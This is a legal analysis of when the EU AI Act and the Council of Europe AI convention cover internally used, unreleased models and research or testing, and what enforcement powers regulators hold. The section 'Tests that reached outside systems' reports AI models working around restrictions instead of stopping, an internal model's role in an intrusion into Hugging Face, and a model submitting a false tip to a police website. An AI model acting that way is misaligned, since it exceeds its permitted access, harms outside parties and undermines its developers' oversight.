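Article 2(1)(a) covers systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but it covers general-purpose models only when the provider places them on the market. On a plain reading, a company could therefore use an unreleased model in every department without taking on any duties for the model itself.

A coding tool is unlikely to be high-risk, so the Act would impose few requirements on it as a system. The duties that matter fall on the provider of the general-purpose model behind it. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), a law-firm guide, lists these duties, which include documenting the model's capabilities and limitations, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce that risk. Pistillo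 points out that companies that have signed the EU's code of practice would then have to evaluate their internal models for the ability to automate AI research.

Pistillo's main answer to the plain reading comes from Recital 97. If a provider builds its own general-purpose model into its own AI system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The companies with the most advanced models mostly use general-purpose models internally, and these need an interface, tools and access to company data to be of much use. Adding those components turns the model into a system. When staff in the EU begin to use the system, the company puts it into service, so under the recital the model also counts as placed on the market. Only a model that nobody has built into a system would not be covered, and Pistillo thinks few of those are in serious use.

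This argument is weak because it depends entirely on a recital. Pistillo cites a judgment of the Court of Justice under which a recital may help to interpret a rule, but elsewhere rejects a generous reading of Recital 109 because a recital cannot override an article. A developer could make the same objection here. If legislators had wanted putting into service to trigger the duties for models, they could have added those words to Article 2(1)(a), as they did for systems. The best response is that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" includes and doesn't add a trigger. That reading is reasonable, but it stretches a term that Article 3 defines as supply in the course of a commercial activity.

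A broader reading of "placing on the market" could cover internal use without relying on the recital. An EU regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models include some internal processes among their examples of placing on the market. Pistillo doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words, and notes that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It also conflicts with the *Blue Guide*, under which supply requires at least two parties.

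Pistillo also warns that if internal general-purpose models are exempt, the Act would apply to in-house systems built on narrow models but not to those built on the most capable ones. This argument is persuasive only if the model's exemption extends to the system built on it, and nothing in Article 2(1)(a) requires that. An in-house recruitment system would be high-risk whichever kind of model it contained. The gap does exist for systems that aren't high-risk, such as coding agents, because only the duties for models would cover them.

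Developers can also cite the exclusion in Article 3(63) for models "used for" research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The exclusion doesn't determine when a model goes on the market, and if that happens under Recital 97 as soon as staff begin to use the model in a working system, the exclusion ends then. But its wording helps a developer whose engineers use one model to build another. Article 2(8) exempts research *regarding* a system, which suggests that the system is what the researchers are studying, whereas a model "used for" development could just as well be a tool. Recital 97 has a narrower version of the exclusion that covers only models used for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping, so a model that also helped the sales department would not qualify.

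Recital 97 itself contains the most important limit on Pistillo's argument. Under the recital, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not "essential for providing a product or a ..." and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this sentence in a footnote but leaves it out of the conclusion, which makes coverage look simpler than it is. Anyone who relies on the recital to bring internal models under the Act must also accept this exception.

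The exception's scope depends on the word "essential". The recital requires that the *process* not be essential, whichever tool the company uses for it. A developer therefore can't rely on the exception just because its engineers could write the code by hand or use an older model. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve, which Pistillo mentions as an internal system built on a general-purpose model, has made Google's data centres more efficient and improved its AI training. Running data centres is essential to selling cloud services, so using AlphaEvolve for that would probably fall outside the exception, even though the data centres would work without it.

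A developer has a better case for claiming the exception when the model helps only with early research. Training a future model may be essential to selling that model, but the company isn't providing it to anyone yet and may never do so. A company that used each unreleased model only to build the next could claim the exception until one of them reached customers.

The condition about people's rights is easier to apply to planned uses than to accidents. A model that ranks job applicants affects their rights, and one that tidies up code normally doesn't. But if an internal coding agent broke into another company's systems and copied personal data, it would have affected people's rights, even though its developer had good reason to consider the process internal until then.

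### A coding model in Dublin

Suppose an American company trains a general-purpose model that is especially good at coding. The company has released nothing from the same pre-training run. In June it connects the model to its code repository and gives access to 200 engineers in Dublin, who use it to write the training software for the company's next commercial model. The weights stay on servers in the United States.

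The model, with its interface and access to the repository, is an AI system. The engineers in the EU use it for real coding, so the company has probably put it into service for its own use. Pistillo gives staff in EU offices as an example of own use in the EU, but notes that the meaning of "in the Union" is unsettled. The company could argue that its servers are in America, but that defence is weak because Article 3(11) refers to use, and the engineers use the system in Dublin.

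If an Irish subsidiary employed the engineers, the American parent would be supplying the system to a separate company, which could be a deployer, and the system would still go into service. It could also be easier to show that the model itself is on the market, because there would be the two parties that the *Blue Guide* requires. The parent would have to argue that sharing a tool within a corporate group isn't supply in the course of a commercial activity.

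So the exemption in Article 2(8) has probably ended for the system, but the company has gained few duties because the system isn't high-risk. The duties that would matter apply to the model. Under Recital 97, the model counts as being on the market unless the engineers' work is a purely internal process that isn't essential to a product. The engineers are building the company's next product and need training software to make it, so the Commission would have the stronger argument. The company's strongest defence would be Article 3(63), since its engineers are using the model for development. To overcome that defence, the Commission would have to persuade a court that a recital can determine when a model reaches the market. A cautious company would prepare to comply, but one that refused would have a respectable case.

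Small changes to the facts can change the answer:

| What happens | Has the company put the system into service in the EU? | Do the duties for general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The Dublin engineers only run prepared tests | Probably not | Probably not |
| The Dublin engineers build the next commercial model with it | Probably | Probably, but open to challenge |
| Lawyers in Dublin use it to summarise published judgments | Probably | Probably not |
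| Recruiters in Dublin use it to rank applicants | Probably, as a high-risk system | Probably |
| Only American engineers use it, and Dublin receives their code | Probably not | Probably not |
| The company already sells an earlier version from the same run in the EU | Probably | Yes, on the Commission's approach |

The last two rows matter most in practice. A company that already sells a version from the same pre-training run gains little from showing that internal use does not count as making a system available. The Commission regards the internal version as the same model, and, as Arnold & Porter note, the duties apply throughout a model's life. The dispute therefore mainly concerns new runs from which the company has released nothing, and those are likely to include its most advanced models.

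A company can also avoid most of the dispute by switching off access for its European offices. The model would do the same work in California, with the same risk of escape or theft, but only the weak argument about outputs would remain. The location of users therefore matters as much to an inspector as their number. The system might keep its exemption while thousands of engineers use it in San Francisco, but lose it once a single engineer in Dublin uses it for real work.

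### Internal use under the convention

The Council of Europe's convention has no equivalent of the Act's words "for own use". Its explanatory report suggests that "made available for use" means supplied to a recipient. On that reading, a developer could let its whole staff use a system without making it available, because employees are part of the company.

The opposite reading relies on the ordinary meaning of the words. If 5,000 employees can open a system and work with it, it is available for use, and Article 3(3) does not require the users to be outsiders. This reading fits a human rights treaty well, because an authority can harm people with a system that only its own officials use. The explanatory report gives the first reading slightly more support, but a state could adopt either.

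The choice may matter less than it does under the Act, because the convention exempts only research and development activities. If a ministry builds a system and its officials use it to decide benefit claims, they aren't doing research on it, so the exemption wouldn't cover that use even if the system had never been "made available". Calling the project a trial would not help the ministry much, because the exemption also excludes testing that could interfere with human rights.

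The Dublin engineers are a harder case because they are using an unreleased system as a tool to research and develop the next model, and the convention does not specify how to treat a system used that way. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so the Act would decide the Dublin case. A state outside the EU would have to interpret the convention itself. Because the convention only requires states to "address" the risks from private companies, such a state could ratify it and still leave companies' internal use unregulated.

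## When do research and testing lose their exemption?

An unreleased system can come under the rules because of its purpose or the effect of testing it, even if no employee uses it for ordinary work.

### What "sole purpose" requires

The AI Act's sole-purpose test matters only after a system goes into service. Until then, Article 2(8) exempts work on it even if the developer hopes to sell the result. Afterwards the developer has to rely on Article 2(6), which exempts the system only if the developer built it specifically for scientific research and development and put it into service for nothing else.

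In a peer-reviewed study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Meszaros and colleagues apply these conditions to medical examples. A university is exempt if it builds a system to analyse cancer images and uses it only in the laboratory, but a hospital research unit is not exempt if it builds a diagnostic system and then uses it in routine care. A university that buys a company's diagnostic tool is not exempt either, even if it uses the tool only for research, because the company didn't build it for science.

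The hardest case Meszaros and colleagues discuss is a melanoma detector that its developers start as a tool for hospitals but finish, and use, only for research. Read literally, Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act does not exempt it, which they consider illogical. A court could avoid that result by considering the developers' purpose when they completed the system. But the Act doesn't specify when purpose should be assessed, and an outsider would struggle to establish what the developers intended at any point.

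Pistillo takes "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6) to mean that the system must be custom-built and have only one purpose. Under this reading, a general-purpose model would rarely qualify, even if it is currently used for science. But the article refers to "AI systems *or* AI models", so a laboratory might build a purely scientific system around an ordinary general-purpose model and claim the exemption for the system alone. Pistillo leaves open whether this claim would succeed. Even if it did, the company that supplies the model should still have to meet its own duties.

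Wernick and Meding are stricter, writing that a system fails the test if it "may be used" for any product-oriented research. Recital 25, which they cite, has those words, but it applies them to systems that are already outside the exemption, so it doesn't make possible commercial use a reason to exclude a system. If it did, few systems would qualify for the exemption, since a model that finds patterns in proteins for a biologist could also find them for a drug company.

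The test also makes it risky to study the practices that the Act bans. A scientist who wants to examine a company's social-scoring system cannot rely on Article 2(6), because the company did not build the system for research. Wernick and Meding warn that using the system in-house could make the scientist's institution liable as a deployer. They conclude that the Act leaves very little room for such work, although studying harmful systems may be necessary for building better ones.

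### Separating science from product development

The AI Act does not define "scientific research and development", and according to Meszaros and colleagues, EU law has no harmonised definition of scientific research. Pistillo therefore looks to REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. REACH exempts scientific research from some of its duties and restrictions, and has a separate notification procedure for product-oriented research. The table gives REACH's two definitions, with examples from the European Chemicals Agency's guidance and the AI equivalents that Pistillo suggests.

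| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in REACH | Experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of a substance a year | Scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance |
| Usual setting | A laboratory | A pilot plant or full-scale production |
| Examples with chemicals | Laboratory analysis, routine quality control | Scaling up a production process, investigating where a substance could be applied |
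| Suggested AI equivalents | Training a model with a deliberate flaw in order to study the flaw; tracing how a model computes its answers | Training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems; getting more work out of the same chips |

Pistillo draws two criteria from these definitions, the scale and the purpose of the research. In one experiment that meets both, OpenAI researchers trained models similar to GPT-2, a now largely outdated design, and forced most of the weights to zero so that the remaining computation was easier to follow. Another example is a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

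Pistillo doubts both criteria. Some very large scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, have little to do with developing products, and advanced AI may make such projects more common. Purpose is also an unclear criterion, because a general discovery about how models learn may become the basis of a company's next product. Pistillo also suggests that the phrase may refer only to science in other fields that uses AI, not to AI research. The fruit-fly model would still qualify on that reading, but the OpenAI experiment would not.

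The scale criterion is also hard to apply to AI. REACH's one-tonne limit works because inspectors can weigh the substance. The AI Act has no equivalent figure for research, and the obvious candidate, the amount of computation, would misclassify some projects. It could exclude a scientist who needs a frontier model to study how such models compute their answers, and exempt a start-up building a commercial product on a very small model.

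The choice of REACH as the comparison also matters because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) calls for a broad reading of scientific research. That reading includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and the GDPR does not mention scale. If a court used this definition, much of what AI companies do before a launch would count as science. A court is unlikely to do so, because Recital 25 of the AI Act contrasts science with product-oriented research, which the GDPR's definition largely includes. REACH is the closer match, but nothing in the AI Act requires a court to follow it.

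The "controlled conditions" part of REACH's definition would transfer best to AI. Under the guidance, this means procedures that minimise or control people's exposure to the substance, such as letting only qualified staff handle it and collecting the waste. An inspector can check for the equivalents in an AI laboratory, such as limits on who can run a model and what it can connect to, without working out anyone's motives. Pistillo suggests that these precautions may be one reason to regulate science more lightly, since an accident in a controlled experiment is likely to do less damage.

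Michèle Finck, a law professor, published the best-known critique of the exemptions, *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, in 2025. According to a summary from her chair at the University of Tübingen, her main argument is that the exemptions are ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers can't tell when their work is outside the Act. She concludes that the exemptions may not provide the safe space that legislators wanted, and calls for clearer guidance. Kostov (2026) sees a similar paradox. A complete exclusion should be the strongest protection available, yet the Act's exclusion for scientific research can still seem insufficient because it covers only AI whose "sole purpose" is that research.

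Both mainly address the risk that the Act might wrongly catch scientists. The same ambiguity also helps a company that wants to avoid the Act, since a regulator can hardly prove that a claim to the exemption is false when the words have no settled meaning. Guidance would help with both problems if it named facts an outsider could check.

### When a research result ends up in a product

Suppose a company's laboratory trains a small model to study why language models invent facts. It puts the model into service for that research alone and publishes its findings. A year later, the company's product team uses the findings to train a better chatbot. Did the small model have a solely scientific purpose?

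The research system probably qualified for the exemption. Article 2(6) refers to the purposes for which the developer built the system and put it into service, and the product team's later decision doesn't change those purposes. If useful findings ended the exemption, it would protect only research that turned out to be useless. The chatbot is a separate system and has to comply in its own right.

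The answer changes if the product team uses the model itself. The exemption is then best read as ending when the commercial use begins, because the company is putting the model into service for a new purpose. The earlier research stays exempt, though the company may need records of it to show that the model meets the requirements for design and data. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model built for research loses its exemption retroactively once someone finds a commercial use for it, or whether nobody may ever use it commercially, but neither reading seems right.

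The difficult cases are in between, such as when the product team uses the small model to generate training data for the chatbot but never gives customers access to the model. The company could point out that Article 2(6) also exempts a scientific system's output. But a model that regularly produces material for a commercial product has a second purpose, so the exemption should end for both the model and its output.

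A regulator would need to know what moved from the laboratory to the product team. The company has a strong claim to the exemption if it transferred only knowledge. If it transferred weights, generated data or code, it has to explain why it used them and when it decided to. An early plan to transfer them would suggest that the project had a commercial purpose from the start.

Documents written before the results were known, such as a research proposal, funding application or ethics review, are also useful evidence. They are weak on their own, because a company that expects to need the exemption can write a scientific-sounding proposal. The project's day-to-day running is harder to fake. Relevant facts include which department paid for the computing, whether product managers set the goals, and whether the model ever had access to the company's product code.

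Another fact to check is whether a company with decisive influence over a laboratory gets preferential access to its results. Contracts and publication dates can show this. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining by research organisations, and an organisation does not qualify if such a company gets preferential access. Quintais (2025) discusses the definition in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*. The same condition would be too strict for the AI exemption, because a corporate laboratory's owner nearly always sees the results first. Preferential access would work better as one piece of evidence. A laboratory that publishes its findings when it hands them to the product team has a better claim to be doing science than one that never publishes.

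A company's involvement should not by itself count against a project. Meszaros and colleagues note that some public funders require universities to have a commercial partner, even for work with no clear application. They add that honest researchers often can't judge at the outset whether their work will have commercial uses. Universities tend to be more open about their research, so they can more easily show that its purpose is scientific, but whether an organisation is public or private does not determine whether that purpose is scientific.

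### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines such testing as the temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Meszaros and colleagues point out that the Act does not define "real-world conditions" themselves, so developers have to infer which settings count.

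Articles 60 and 61 set the conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, in the real world before release. As legislators adopted them in 2024, the main ones are:

- **Plan.** The developer sends a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where the test will take place, and the authority approves it. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, that normally counts as approval.
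- **Registration.** The developer registers the test in an EU database. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry, unless the developer agrees to make it public.
- **Consent.** Participants agree in advance, after learning about the test's aims, duration and conditions. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.
- **Limits.** The test lasts no more than six months, which the developer can extend by another six. Qualified people oversee it, and they must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

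Police tests can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must not harm the participants, and the developer must delete their personal data afterwards. Developers can also test in a regulatory sandbox, a testing environment that an authority supervises.

A test that meets all the conditions does not count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A developer that ignores the conditions loses this protection, and an authority could then treat the test as a release. Unusually, these rules also require a developer to file something during the research phase. If an authority finds an unregistered hospital trial of a high-risk system, it can pursue the missing registration as a breach without establishing anyone's purpose.

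However, the rules leave a large gap for systems that are not high-risk. Article 2(8) withdraws the exemption from all real-world testing, but Article 60 applies only to high-risk systems, as its title in the AI Act Explorer shows. A developer that tests an ordinary coding agent on live systems therefore loses the exemption for that test but doesn't have to submit a plan or register the test. Losing the exemption may change very little, because most of the Act's other duties still begin only when a system or model goes on the market or into service. The postponement of the high-risk duties further reduces the effect for now.

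The boundary can be hard to find even for high-risk systems. Meszaros and colleagues discuss a diagnostic system that records conversations and patient data in a hospital room and sends them to the developer's laboratory, but shows the doctors nothing. They conclude that this may still be real-world testing, because the developer is testing the system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The exemption might still apply if the developer used the data only to check the hardware or the connection.

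They worry more broadly that developers could carry out what amounts to real-world testing while calling it laboratory research. In their hypothetical examples, developers move trials abroad, mix live data into a supposed simulation, or declare only part of a system to the authorities. They don't report any company doing this. They expect such schemes to fail because they read Article 2 as covering any system that affects people in the EU. That may be too optimistic about trials abroad, because Article 2(1)(c) depends on whether someone uses the system's output in the EU, and a developer could argue that a trial on patients elsewhere produces output only for their doctors.

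### The convention's condition on testing

Under Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's convention, by contrast, testing loses its exemption if it has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Despite the "and", a threat to one of the three is presumably enough, since paragraph 25 of the explanatory report uses "or" when it describes the systems the treaty covers. It does not matter whether the test takes place in a laboratory or a hospital, or whether it matches the system's intended purpose.

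Under the AI Act, whether the silent hospital system is exempt depends on what the developer is testing. Under the convention, recording patients' conversations could interfere with their right to privacy, and so end the exemption, even if the developer were only checking the microphone. Strong safeguards, such as informed consent, might reduce the potential for interference enough to keep the exemption, but the convention does not specify any.

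"Potential" is a low threshold, and the treaty sets no minimum probability. Nearly any test with real people or a live internet connection could interfere with someone's rights. A state would probably have to read a limit into the treaty, and it could base that limit on Article 1(2), under which a state's measures should reflect how severe and how likely the harm is.

The condition also makes the exemption less important for testing. According to paragraph 26 of the explanatory report, the treaty covers only activities in the life of AI systems that have the potential to interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law. Testing a system without that potential would be outside the treaty anyway. The exemption matters more for earlier work, such as designing and training a system that could affect people's rights once it is in use.

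That earlier work may also lose its exemption. Under the AI Act, a real-world test loses the exemption but the rest of the project keeps it. Paragraph 33 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report describes safe testing as a condition for exempting "research and development activities", which could mean that one dangerous test brings the whole project under the treaty. Article 3(3) of the treaty can also be read more narrowly, so that only the test loses the exemption. That reading is easier to defend because a risky test does not make earlier design work more dangerous.

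To apply the condition, someone has to assess a test's risks before it starts. The treaty requires states to assess risks, but not for exempt research, so a state may have no duty to require the assessment it needs to decide whether a test is exempt. It could solve this in domestic law by asking developers for a short written assessment before certain kinds of test.

### Tests that reached outside systems

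The clearest recent examples of research affecting outsiders come from AI companies' own reports. OpenAI's internal-only research model played the largest confirmed part in the July intrusion into Hugging Face. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Five days later, Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), about the Commission and the two companies.

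Article 2(8) exempts testing only until a model is released. Fortune reported in October that in one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Haiku 4.5 had been on public sale since 2025, so testing it was no longer exempt, and calling the work an internal evaluation would not restore the exemption. OpenAI's internal-only model is a better test of the exemption's limits, unless the company had already released another version from the same pre-training run.

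Such an incident may not count as "testing in real world conditions" under the AI Act. A developer could argue that the definition covers only deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and that nobody intends a research model to break into another company's computers. The definition also describes a developer gathering data to check the system's compliance. Articles 60 and 61 fit a planned trial with known participants, but a developer can't ask a website's owner for consent if it doesn't expect its model to visit the site.

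An authority could answer that the developer's plans are irrelevant. If a developer gives a model live internet access during an evaluation, the environment is not simulated, and the model's online actions take place in the real world. This argument is fairly strong when the developer chose to provide the connection, but weaker when the model escaped an environment the developer reasonably believed was closed. Even if the authority won, it might gain little, because a general-purpose model is not automatically high-risk and Article 60 would impose no conditions on the test.

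The convention's condition fits these incidents much better. It covers "testing or similar activities", which is broad enough to include training in which a model acts on live websites, and it does not depend on the developer's intent. A false tip could lead the police to suspect an innocent person, and an intrusion could expose private data, so both have the potential to interfere with people's rights. That potential exists as soon as the model can reach outside systems, even if it does no damage.

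An inspector applying the condition could therefore check which networks the model could reach during the test, which passwords it had, who was watching, and how quickly they could stop it. A company that cuts off live internet access, as Anthropic did, has a much better claim to the exemption for its later evaluations than for its earlier ones. Both companies' incidents also make it harder for any developer to argue that the danger from a connected test is only theoretical. For companies in the EU, though, the exemption depends on the AI Act's definition of real-world testing, which fits these incidents badly.

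## What may a regulator demand from a developer that claims the exemption?

An authority that doubts a claim to the exemption needs a legal power to demand the facts, even from a company that says the law does not apply to it.

The AI Act sets separate enforcement powers for general-purpose models and for systems. The Commission enforces the duties for models through the AI Office, its department for AI regulation, while national market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. Many in-house tools at large AI developers fit that description. In the Dublin example, where engineers use their employer's unreleased model to write training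 software, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the coding tool built around it.

National authorities remain responsible for supervising some of these systems, including those for critical infrastructure and the courts. If a national authority has good reason to suspect a company that the AI Office supervises, it can refer the case to the AI Office, which then has four months to say whether it will act.

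The main powers over systems began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 74*. The rules on models became enforceable the same day.

### Requests for information about a model

An investigation would probably begin with a letter requesting information. Under *Article 91* in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires for general-purpose models, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess the provider's compliance. A developer that believes it is exempt may not have this documentation. The additional information is more useful because it can include when staff first used a model, which offices had access and the names of any outside recipients.

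The Commission can request information under Article 91 without suspecting a breach. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, a deadline, and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The AI Office may talk to the company first. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

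The Commission has sent similar requests in competition cases for decades, and the judgments on them suggest two limits. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may demand facts and existing documents but may not make a company admit an infringement. The Commission could therefore ask who had accounts on a system in June, but not whether the company had released it unlawfully. In *HeidelbergCement* (2016), the Court annulled a long questionnaire because the Commission had described the suspected infringement too vaguely. The same objection might apply if the Commission wrote only that it had heard about a new model.

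### Access to the model

If a developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* in the European Commission's text also allows an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code.

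The procedural rules that the Commission adopted on 20 July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), make this power broader than the article suggests. Evaluators may get the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

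An evaluation is better at showing what a model can do than who has used it. In an exemption case, its main value is probably access to hosting infrastructure, which may hold records of use, although the access has to suit the evaluation's objectives. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but when it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against many of the specialists who know these models best, because AI companies pay them to test models before release.

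The rules on access to source code are much stricter for systems. *Article 74* in the European Commission's text gives market surveillance authorities access to a high-risk system's code only if they need it to assess whether the system meets the Act's technical requirements, and only after other tests and documents have proved insufficient. An authority could not use this power just to find out whether a system had left the laboratory. The article also requires providers of high-risk systems to give authorities full access to their documentation and training data where that is relevant and necessary.

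### Inspections

Articles 91 to 93 do not allow the Commission to enter a developer's offices, but national authorities can enter business premises unannounced. Their power comes from Article 14 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, Regulation 2019/1020, which the AI Act extends to AI systems. They can also demand details of a product's supply chain and distribution network, and obtain samples under a cover identity. For example, an official could sign up for a supposedly closed trial as an ordinary customer to see whether the developer grants access.

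The July amendment gives the AI Office these powers for the systems it supervises. Under the amendment, the office can ask for information by a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or by a decision, which it must answer. During an inspection, officials can examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Police can help if the company obstructs them. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether it is necessary.

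The AI Office can also order a company to explain its systems and to retain data and documents. A retention order is especially useful against a developer that claims to be exempt, because the developer could otherwise delete its operating logs as routine housekeeping. The AI Office would have to issue the order before the logs are deleted. The amendment lets the office use its investigative powers before it opens a formal investigation, which requires reasonable grounds to suspect a breach.

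These powers could help the AI Office investigate the model as well as the system. The office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, but these include enforcing the duties for models. If inspectors in Dublin copied the coding tool's access records, the Commission could also cite them in a case about the underlying model. The office would be wise to name both subjects in advance. In *Deutsche Bahn* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions because the Commission had told its inspectors, before an earlier inspection, about a separate suspicion that the earlier inspection did not cover.

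Officials may enter only premises in the EU. The amendment also allows remote inspections, but if the servers are in California, an inspection depends on the company's cooperation and its fear of fines.

### Orders and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Restricting or recalling a model has little effect if nobody outside the company has it. Only the request to reduce risk could directly change how a company uses a model in-house.

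The Commission's procedural rules also allow urgent interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission must first make a preliminary finding that someone has infringed the Act, and a developer that has released nothing could reply that it has no duties under the Act. Even an order blocking a launch would not stop the developer's staff from using the model.

| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Applies to AI since |
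|---|---|---|---|
| Request information about a model (Article 91) | Commission | A need to assess compliance | 2 August 2026 |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | AI Office | Insufficient information, or systemic risk | 2 August 2026 |
| Request corrective measures for a model (Article 93) | Commission | Need for compliance, or serious concern after an evaluation | 2 August 2026 |
| Inspect and request information about a system (Article 74 and Regulation 2019/1020) | National authorities | A need to check a system that the Act covers | 2 August 2026 |
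| Inspect a system and order its developer to retain records (Article 75a) | AI Office | The same, with reasonable suspicion for a formal investigation | 2 August 2026 |
| Fine a company over a system (Article 99) | National authorities; the AI Office for systems it supervises | A breach, obstruction or a false answer | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2026 for the AI Office |
| Fine a company over a model (Article 101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, obstruction or a false answer | 2 August 2026 |

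Article 101 allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on models, refusing access or giving misleading information. Article 99 sets a lower maximum for misleading information about systems, at €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore pay up to €600 million for a misleading answer about its model and up to €200 million for the same answer about the system built on it.

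The AI Office can also charge daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company answers a formal request or admits inspectors. For the same company, that would be about €2.7 million a day. The Act has no daily penalty for models, so a wealthy developer might pay a single fine rather than hand over its weights.

Fines for false answers matter more here than in most fields. If a company tells the Commission that nobody outside the company has used its model, and a customer's invoice later proves otherwise, the Commission can penalize the company for the false answer as well as the release. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to check with the engineers before writing that a model is "only research".

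### Can a developer be exempt from the investigation too?

Most of these powers apply to "providers". A developer that has neither placed anything on the market nor put a system into service could argue that it is not a provider under the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, and so does not have to answer. It could object to inspections on similar grounds, because Article 74 extends the 2019 regulation only to systems "falling within the scope" of the AI Act, and Article 2(8) puts unreleased research outside that scope.

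On this reading, the Commission would have to prove that the exemption had ended before it could ask for the evidence. That would make its powers nearly useless against the companies most likely to claim the exemption falsely. But the argument has a basis in the text, and a company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to make it.

The argument is weak for a company that already sells a general-purpose model in the EU, as the largest developers do, because such a company is plainly a provider. Article 91 lets the Commission ask about the company's compliance "with this Regulation", not only about the model it sells, so the Commission could ask whether a second model is also on the market. The company would have a better case for refusing access to the second model, because Article 92 covers only "the general-purpose AI model concerned".

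Article 52 also suggests that a company can be a provider before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers often know this from their training plans, long before they have anything to sell. The duty would lose much of its purpose if nobody could be a provider until launch. A developer could still argue that the notification duty doesn't apply to unreleased research models, because Article 3(63) excludes them from the definition of a general-purpose model.

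An authority can sometimes avoid the problem by asking someone other than the developer. A bank that uses an unreleased system to sort loan applications is a deployer, and Article 74 extends the 2019 regulation to deployers. The bank can't claim that it was researching the system. A national authority would have to make the request, because the AI Office supervises deployers only when they belong to the same group as the provider. Data protection authorities can also investigate an unreleased model if its developer trained it on personal data, but under the GDPR rather than the AI Act.

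### What EU courts have decided in similar cases

No court has yet decided whether the research exemptions block an investigation. The closest precedents come from competition, data protection and procurement law.

In *Slovak Telekom* (2012), the Commission had asked a telephone company for information about its conduct before Slovakia joined the EU in May 2004. The company objected that EU competition law had not applied to it then. The General Court upheld the requests because the information could help the Commission understand conduct after accession, for which the company was answerable. The Commission could similarly argue that it needs records from a model's exempt period to establish when that period ended.

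*Nexans* also supports the Commission. Its inspectors had taken documents from a French cable maker about projects outside Europe, and in 2014 the Court of Justice accepted that such documents could help it investigate a suspected cartel affecting the EU market. But in 2012 the General Court had annulled part of the inspection decision, because the Commission lacked reasonable grounds to suspect a cartel in some of the cables the decision covered. A regulator can therefore examine documents about activity outside its jurisdiction to establish a breach within it, provided it has reasonable grounds to suspect one.

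Neither case fully answers the developer's argument. Competition law applies to "undertakings", a term that covers almost any business, so both companies were clearly subject to the Commission's powers. A start-up that has never released a model could argue that, unlike Slovak Telekom, it has no later, regulated conduct to investigate. A court would probably still reject that argument, since accepting it would let companies end an investigation by asserting the fact in dispute. The start-up could get a ruling by challenging a formal decision in the General Court, but the challenge would not automatically suspend the decision.

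Once the authority has the facts, it can argue for a narrow reading of the exemption. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner's security camera also recorded the public footpath outside. Data protection law exempted "purely personal or household" activities, but the Court of Justice read this exception narrowly and held that it did not cover a camera pointed at a public space. The "sole purpose" condition in Article 2(6) is closely similar, so the authority could argue that a scientific system that also serves a product team falls outside the exemption.

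Reading exceptions narrowly helps a regulator less with Article 2(8), because the dispute there is mostly about whether the developer has placed something on the market or put it into service. Those terms define when the Act's duties begin and are not exceptions to it. A developer could also cite the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects scientific research, against a reading that left the exemption with little effect.

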